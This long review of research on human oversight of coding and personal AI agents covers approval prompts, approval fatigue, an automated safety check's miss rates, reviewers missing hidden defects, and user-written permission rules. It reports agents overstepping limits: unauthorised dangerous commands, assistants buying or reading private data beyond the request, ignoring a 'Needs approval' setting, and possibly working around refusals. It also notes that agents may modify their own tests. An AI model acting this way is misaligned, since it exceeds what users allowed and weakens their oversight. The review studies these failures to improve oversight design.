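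An approval rate says very little about whether users notice danger. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the user refuses (her catch rate) and *r* the share of harmless prompts that she refuses. Then

approval rate = *d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Catching every dangerous prompt instead of none lowers a user's approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. A user who refuses 30 prompts in 1,000 has an approval rate of 97% whether or not the dangerous one is among them. A user who reads every prompt attentively and refuses only the dangerous one has an approval rate of 99.9%.

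The approval rate also leaves out actions that users have told the agent not to ask about. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow-rule for commands. Some of these rules permitted any command, and many more permitted any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had either turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. These numbers are better evidence than the approval rate that people found the prompts burdensome, because these users took steps to get rid of them.

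Users were far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. This makes it unlikely that they approve everything by reflex, but does not prove that they are better at finding faults in plans than in commands. Users may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, and some see plans because they chose to review one before the agent changes anything. In He and colleagues' experiment on everyday tasks, most people trusted faulty plans.

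Users may also care more about plans because a plan settles what they will get. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A language model identified the decisions in each session and who made them. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Each user message set off about ten actions on average. Developers who leave the choice of commands to the agent may have no opinion on most of the commands it asks them to approve.

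Even when users decide on the approach themselves, the agent may influence their choice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect analysed data with a coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent argued for. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

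More than half of the participants considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But the trial shows that an agent can largely determine an expert's decisions even when the expert is free to choose differently, and this influence would not appear in approval records.

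### The planted command

Measuring the catch rate directly requires knowing which prompts are dangerous. For a study described in its August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

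Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full results:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the check allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. People as inattentive as these testers would therefore add almost nothing to the check. They might do better if they saw only a few doubtful cases instead of a long series of routine ones, but the study did not test this.

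Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length. The decline in testers' refusals is consistent with approval fatigue and with the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it did not, testers who worked quickly and read little may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it. Even the early refusal rate was low, so fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the failures.

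The comparison between people and the check is strong in that both judged the same commands, but it is a weaker guide to what developers do at work. The testers had no files to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer whose own database is at risk has much more reason to read the prompt and knows the project well enough to recognise a command that does not belong. However, people may take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated. The study shows that a prompt alone does not make people examine a command, but it does not establish that developers miss 86% of dangerous commands in their own projects.

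The published results also give only the testers' catch rate, not how often they refused harmless prompts. Anthropic measured the automated check's false alarms separately in March, using 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The check blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions.

As a rough illustration, if 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would stop about nine of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones at the rates above. A user who refused 3% of prompts would refuse 300 actions, and if she caught dangerous ones no more often than the testers did, only one or two of those would be dangerous. Most of her other refusals would not be mistakes, since she might have wanted the agent to do something else. The check's false alarms also do little harm, because the agent can usually find another way.

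The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes than on planted commands. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 cases in which Claude Code had tried to take a dangerous action that an employee hadn't authorised, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the check. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" a set of changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

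Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but notes that the check still let through 11% of the planted commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that a missed bad command would matter less.

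### Harm and output in real sessions

The August article also compares real sessions, which avoids the artificial setting but introduces other problems. Between May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model rated how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A rating of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Actions the user had not explicitly requested caused harm rated 7 or higher in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level tested.

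Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on. For example, developers might have kept manual approval for live systems, where a mistake does more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. Longer sessions have more chances to trigger a flag, so flagging rates could well differ, though longer sessions also give the agent more time to do harm.

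Some of the harmful actions counted under "manual approval" may have run without anyone looking at them. Many users had allow-rules that let commands through without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. Some of the difference between the two modes could therefore come from commands that nobody saw, rather than commands that somebody approved without thinking. This may not matter much to a company choosing between the modes as people actually use them, but it does matter for judging how well people review the prompts they see.

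Removing the prompts may also increase output. At business customers that had adopted auto mode, developers who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project). Fewer interruptions probably save some time, but this comparison is also observational, and the most productive developers may have been the first to switch. The number of pull requests does not measure their quality, and missed defects in finished code could cancel out part of the gain.

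### Why developers approve what they have not read

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Approve by default | 21% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |
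| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 77% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 64% |
| More willing to grant permission in an isolated environment | 82% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |

Some interviewees had become used to the prompts. One had worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Another said having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A third approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Others relied on a sandbox or backups. Approving quickly may be sensible for them, because a mistake would do little lasting damage.

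Approvals therefore reflect more than trust. In the survey, 57% said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, but developers can also approve out of hurry or habit. Anthropic described the gradual rise in automatic approval among experienced users as a sign of growing trust, but it had no questionnaire data to distinguish trust from weariness. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. A system that learned from a tired user's approvals might stop requesting permission when she still wanted to be asked.

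These answers are self-reported. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, far more than the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who stopped the planted command. The groups and settings differ, and someone can read a command carefully without understanding its effects. But people tend to overestimate their own care, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than 34% had actually become less careful.

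Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful with approval prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The finished code may show no trace of a command that deletes a database or sends a password to an outside service, so a careful reviewer who expects to catch every problem there could miss it.

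Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Developers who approve more freely may see more go wrong, or they may be more deeply involved with agents in ways the survey did not measure.

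Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to passwords. They may be more careful in general, but the comparison also gives them something concrete to check, which a one-line command often does not.

Refusing an action does not always make clear whether the agent may try another way to finish the task. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while Codex stopped asking but continued to work, and the user could not tell whether it was now respecting the refusals or getting around them. Users often want the agent to look for another way, for instance if it can finish the task without reading a confidential file. But a user who refuses to let it read a password may also mean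 that it should not try anything that requires the password.

In the same survey, 58% of practitioners asked for a lasting record of the agent's activity, and 56% asked for finer control over what it could access. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and how. A developer could then approve reversible actions quickly and focus on the few that are permanent.

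## Programmers who check a coding agent's finished work

A developer who lets a coding agent run without approval prompts may not look at its work until it has finished. She then has to judge all of the work at once rather than a single action, and it may be hundreds of lines of code that run, look tidy and do most of what she asked. She can usually still reject the work, so she is in less of a hurry, but she has to decide how closely to check it without knowing where a mistake might be or whether there is one.

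Developers find it difficult to check an agent's code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who program with AI, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

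### An experiment with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often programmers find such bugs. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, who all knew at least basic Python, did six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. They could read the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their work had to pass a set of supplied checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

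Each round included one task where the agent's code was correct, one where it was visibly broken and failed the checks, and one where it was wrong but passed them. The order varied between participants.

In the billing task, the program had to calculate each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them, so a member who had paid €40 and got it all back would still have a total of €40. Participants could find the defect by reading the code or by testing a charge with an equal refund, which should give a total of zero. Testing a cancelled charge would not expose the defect, because the code would give the right answer.

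Nine of the 12 people who got this version of the billing task fixed its hidden defect, more than for any other hidden defect. The hardest defect was in a program that was meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room but also merged back-to-back ones. Only one person in 12 fixed it.

Overall, participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, a catch rate of 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got each time:

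| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test, for instance by inspecting the code directly.

In 29 of the 43 cases where a participant missed the defect, they never examined a risk specific to the task. Many of these participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In only five cases did the participant produce evidence of the defect and fail to recognise it.

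Programming skill seems to have helped people fix the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Practice with agents may teach people when to interrupt, but finding a fault in finished code requires knowing what correct code would do.

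Programmers may understand code less well when they review it than when they write it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who reviewed each file an agent had changed understood the code better than those who accepted its edits automatically. But on average, the reviewers still understood it less well than people who had used a chatbot instead of an agent.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Time alone was not enough to ensure success, since participants spent longer on the room task (8.7 minutes) than on the billing task (6.1 minutes) but did far worse on it.

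It is hard to say whether developers would do better at work than in the study. They would have more to lose, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But real projects are much larger, and a developer whose agent is usually right has less reason to check its work than someone who finds a fault in two tasks out of three. The researchers also do not report how often people damaged correct code.

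### Feeling careful, looking busy and finding the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them do, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is finding the fault and fixing it.

Participants often checked the agent's work, missed the defect and were still confident in the solution. They did some voluntary checking in 92% of the hidden-defect tasks but fixed only 39% of the defects. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it.

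This is a problem for studies that measure trust only by questionnaire. Confidence in a finished solution differs from trust in the agent because it also depends on how much people trust their own checking. But both are attitudes, and a high score on either can come from someone who tested the refunds or from someone who only saw the checks pass. Counting people's actions doesn't solve the problem either, because most people who missed a defect had run extra checks.

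Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other. They rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the bug may have raised them. Participants who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than the others, so a manager could not use such ratings to identify the best reviewers.

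Participants also spent more of the time without typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several had noticed only when something went wrong that they were not checking properly. One said that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

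The experiment gives some evidence that the effect of seeing a visibly broken task wears off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came straight after a visibly broken task, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. The researchers found a similar difference after adjusting for task difficulty.

But the 9.1% comes from only six people, and with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as about 41%. The figure is also suspiciously low, because participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If their alertness had only worn off, we would expect the rate to return to about that level. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

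Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three solutions. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant suspected a trap in later tasks after failing one that had seemed to go well. Because everyone saw their results, the improvement could also have come from practice rather than feedback. Average confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

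### Reviewers over several months

Real reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback, and they may become less careful as they get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests to public software projects in 2025. From the earlier to the later part of their reviewing, the reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

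Approvals of human-written changes to the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the data best, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approvals rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, but the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time.

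Reviewers also seem to ask fewer questions about agents' code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were about understanding it, compared with 17% of their comments on agent-written code. Reviewers may feel there is nobody to ask. If so, teams lose a chance to find out whether anyone understands the change.

### Warnings and highlights

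*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves it to future research to find out what evidence would improve reviews of AI-written changes. Researchers have tested some possible remedies, though often on other kinds of work.

A tool could point reviewers to the most doubtful parts of the code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers used a code-completion tool that highlighted parts of its suggestions. They worked faster and made more targeted edits when the tool highlighted the parts they were most likely to need to edit. Highlighting the parts that the model had given the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. A useful warning therefore has to predict mistakes, which is harder than reporting the model's uncertainty.

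*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an attempt to highlight risky code in a working review tool. Of 55 pieces of feedback, 48 were negative, and users complained that the tool highlighted test files and routine code. Dissatisfied users may have been more likely to respond, but reviewers could start ignoring the highlights after false alarms like these.

Extra material can also slow a review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials in which an AI wrote fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The slowdown disappeared when the tool collapsed the fixes in reviewers' view and left them to the code's author.

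### Tests as something smaller to check

Another approach is to have people review tests, which are shorter than the code. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants who used AI-generated tests to evaluate code reported less mental effort. But the tests can be wrong too, and *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that coding agents may modify their own tests.

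In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers notice mistakes in AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. For example, one program had to report whether any two numbers in a list were closer together than a given distance. The AI's assertion compared only numbers with different values, so it did not cover the case where a list contains the same number twice.

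Eighty-six Python programmers each judged ten assertions. They correctly identified 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases (roughly 4 out of 5). If 90% of an AI's assertions were correct and reviewers judged them at these rates, 93% of the assertions they accepted would be correct, three percentage points more than without review. They would also reject about a quarter of the correct assertions.

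Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. People were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident than with no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99). Checking an AI's account of code also takes work. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance increased the workload of people reading code, regardless of the code's length or the reader's experience.

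None of these experiments required people to write their own test before accepting the code. The figures from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that such a rule would achieve little unless the test had to cover a requirement that the supplied checks leave out, because most participants already ran extra tests. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 26 of the 35 cases (74%) where they had produced evidence of it. A tool that always produced such evidence might therefore raise the catch rate from 39% towards 74%, although people might be worse at interpreting evidence they had not looked for themselves.

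### Questions, checklists and a second AI

Some remedies try to make reviewers think before accepting the work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five AI-written documents, such as an essay and a news summary, with the AI's plan for each. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the document. Participants first judged whether the work was ready. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked to proceed.

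Identifying an assumption was the most effective way to reduce over-reliance, and it did not increase mental load. Combining it with the "what if" question brought no clear benefit and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, however, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

A checklist can make people too confident if it ticks off items based on the agent's own account. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display of requirements and assumptions. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display marked it with a green tick. This may be why people who used the display were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

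A second AI could check the record independently. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a research paper that an AI agent had written about its own work, and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code. Another four also had the agent's full records and an "audit agent" that could search them and answer questions.

| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
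|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.5 |

This is by far the largest improvement from any of these remedies, but each group had only four people, so one or two good reviewers could account for much of it. Part of the improvement could also come from the agent's records themselves, which the first group did not have, because some of the planted errors may have contradicted only those records.

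The audit agent could be wrong too. In one session it reported a numerical error, but the reviewer used a figure from the paper to show that the agent had confused two quantities. Of the 33 problems that assisted reviewers submitted, 19 did not match a planted error. Some of these may have been real errors that the researchers had not planted, but any false alarms would waste the time of the paper's authors and could lead them to change correct work.

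## Everyday users who set an agent's permissions in advance

A person whose agent handles her email, calendar and bank account could face as many approval prompts as a programmer. She could instead set rules once, before the agent starts, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The agent then prompts her only about the actions she marked "ask".

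Some products already offer these choices. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". However, Claude once created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval".

A user who sets an agent's permissions, like one who sets a level of automation, has to decide in advance. For instance, she must decide whether the agent may spend money when she doesn't yet know what it will try to buy.

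### A simulated day with 18 actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested permission rules written by users with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Participants supervised a scripted assistant that sorted an inbox, got its user to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

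One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group of 35 set their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

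| Average result | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | At most 97.1% |
| Approval prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The last completion rate is an upper limit, because "never" rules blocked 11 of the group's 385 required actions and participants may have refused others when asked.

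After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who set their own rules than among those who approved every action, and 14.5 points lower than among those with automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Rules reduced prompts by about 40% but did not reliably reduce the total time people spent. People who set rules spent an average of 98 seconds answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved every action. Setting the four rules seems to have taken up much of the time they saved.

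### Why people's own rules protected them less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. They chose "never" for 16 rules and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
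| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. Choosing "ask" cannot by itself explain the poor result, because the per-action group in effect had an "ask" rule for everything. The rule-setters approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the per-action group and 46% in the automated-review group. If they had refused as often as the per-action group, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach.

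Some of this gap could exist because people who disliked an action had already ruled it out, so they were never prompted to refuse it. But that cannot explain the lower protection overall, because the 39.6% in the first table includes everything that "never" rules blocked. The participants Yan added to the rules group after random assignment had ended do not explain it either, because the difference from per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people from the original recruitment.

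The experiment does not show why the people who set rules approved more. Perhaps they felt they had already been careful and took each prompt as a sign that their rules were working.

Users also sometimes welcome actions that go beyond their request. In the per-action group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 rule-setters who were asked about it agreed to it. Excluding the phone call, the approval rates for overreach are 32% in the per-action group, 40% with automated review and 61% among the rule-setters, so the pattern remains.

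### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

Before the simulated day, participants said whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act in eight specific cases, two for each category. Yan compared the rule-setters' answers with the rules they went on to write:

| Answers to the two cases in a category | Times this happened | Became an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different from each other | 66 | 53 |
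| Both "ask" | 52 | 51 |
| Both "allow" or both "never" | 22 | 10 |

People who want different things in different cases have good reason to choose "ask". More surprisingly, even after giving the same firm answer twice, participants set the matching rule only 11 times out of 22 (last row). The rule-setters also approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received for overreach that they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

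The broad categories explain part of this reluctance. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. By contrast, every action involving private information was overreach, but 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask" for that category. If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of overreach without losing any required actions, though they could not have known this when they wrote the rule.

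Yan argues that choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise. Before users choose "ask", an interface could show them which actions would prompt them later. It could also suggest a narrower rule after several similar approvals, such as allowing messages to one person but asking about new recipients. For actions that can be undone, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

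### Feeling in control without being better protected

After the task, participants rated five statements from 1 to 7. These covered how much control they felt, how hard the process felt, how unsure they were of their choices, how willing they would be to use the interface for a real assistant, and whether they understood what each decision allowed or denied. All three groups reported high control, and they did not clearly differ on any of the five statements. None of the statements directly measured predictability, though the one about understanding came closest.

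The rule-setters let through about 60% of the agent's overreach and the per-action group about 40%, so feeling in control was a poor guide to protection. But people may feel in control because the agent does what they told it to do. In that sense the rule-setters were right to feel in control, since they had asked for prompts, received them and approved the actions. Yan did not measure trust.

### Why these users refused more than the coding testers

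People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of overreach, whereas Anthropic's coding testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The people who approved every action also did at least as well as automated review, while an automated check did far better than Anthropic's testers.

Automated review produced this result because Yan's reviewer only referred actions to the participant, who then approved almost half of the overreach, whereas Anthropic's check blocked commands itself. If Yan's reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also three of the 11 required ones, including the airport ride. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model or a person is better at recognising overreach. The small difference between the two groups could also be due to chance.

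The number of prompts probably explains little of the difference in refusals. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, perhaps too few to cause approval fatigue, but Anthropic's testers refused few of the planted commands even early in their sessions. In Yan's experiment, people with automated review saw 10 prompts rather than 18 and spent longer on each (about 12 seconds rather than about 8), but they did not refuse more overreach.

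The information in the prompt matters more. "Read your recent bank transactions" is easier to judge than a line of code. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this information matters with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a short prompt gives no sign that the file contains raw invoices.

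| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from spelling out the consequence could be due to chance. Better prompts also took more effort and about twice as long to answer as short ones, which would add up for someone who receives many of them.

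Wording does not fully explain the gap, because even people with the short description refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the coding testers' rate. In both of these experiments, participants only had to approve or refuse requests, and many of the requests were bad (half in one and seven of 18 in the other). The coding testers were trying to get other work done when a single dangerous command appeared. These differences may matter more than the wording.

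In the per-action group, approval of overreach also varied by type of action, from 21% for a public post about the trip to 88% for the phone call. Refusing travel insurance takes no expertise, and someone may refuse it just because she doesn't want it, without noticing that the agent has exceeded its instructions.

### Narrower rules

People may be more willing to give an agent lasting permission when that permission is narrower. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets users allow an action only within limits, such as searching one folder instead of the whole computer. Sixteen people used both this tool and an ordinary one whose "Always Allow" button covered everything a program could do. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions when it had limits and 13.3% when it did not. The narrower permissions then let 41.9% of the agent's actions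 run without a prompt.

These were permissions, whereas the protection in Yan's experiment came from "never" rules. In separate tasks, Li and colleagues asked the same 16 people to write prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone. The tool correctly enforced 45 of the 48. The failures came from vague rules like "don't touch my photos". People can evidently write specific prohibitions when a task requires it, but they may not think of the right ones unprompted.

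People often want the agent to ask first even when they have all the details. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, had 15 people act as shoppers and say how far an agent could go with a particular purchase. When the item suited the shopper, was returnable and had a normal price, participants still didn't let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers, and 33 of those 37 were "confirm first". Narrower rules would therefore probably reduce the number of "ask" choices but still leave many.

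A rule also has to work once the user has set it. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted 120 software tools into categories of action. With a simulated "never" rule for each category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Written instructions are a weak barrier if nothing outside the model enforces them. When Shimizu and colleagues gave 16 AI models a written summary of each person's purchasing rules, all the models made fewer unauthorised purchases, but they still bought in 11% to 48% of the cases where the person had not allowed automatic buying.

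### Permissions learned from past decisions

An agent could also infer the rules from its user's past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an imagined assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number with a travel-booking tool. About 45% of the answers were a firm "always" or "never", compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment, perhaps because the questions were more specific. A system that learned from each person's answers and those of similar people predicted that person's decisions with 85.1% accuracy.

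Shimizu and colleagues found that 30 to 40 of a person's own answers could predict whether they would allow an automatic purchase about 79% of the time. But always predicting that they would refuse would have been right for three-quarters of the answers about clothes and half of those about hotels. Only one person's answers allowed a test of whether preferences carried over between the two, and for that person, preferences learned for one were of little use in predicting the other.

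A system can accurately predict a user's decision even when that decision is a bad one. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed certain data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) similarly found that strictly following phone users' stated privacy preferences could make the outcome less safe, because people tend to grant too many permissions. A system that learned from the rule-setters' answers to prompts would probably have learned to allow most overreach.

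### Rules over weeks instead of one day

A single session of about 11 minutes puts advance rules at a disadvantage in one respect, because people spend all the time needed to set them but use them for only one simulated day. If the rules saved 44 seconds on prompts every day, they would soon save more time than they took to set. But people might also revise them often, which they could not do in the simulation.

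Users who revise their permissions later could end up better protected. Someone who has refused five times to let the agent read her messages may be readier to choose "never". Someone who finds an unwanted charge on her bank statement has a reason to tighten a rule, which Yan's participants lacked because they had no real money at stake. Repeated prompts could equally wear users down until they choose "allow". Many designs would also make revision hard, since only six of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.
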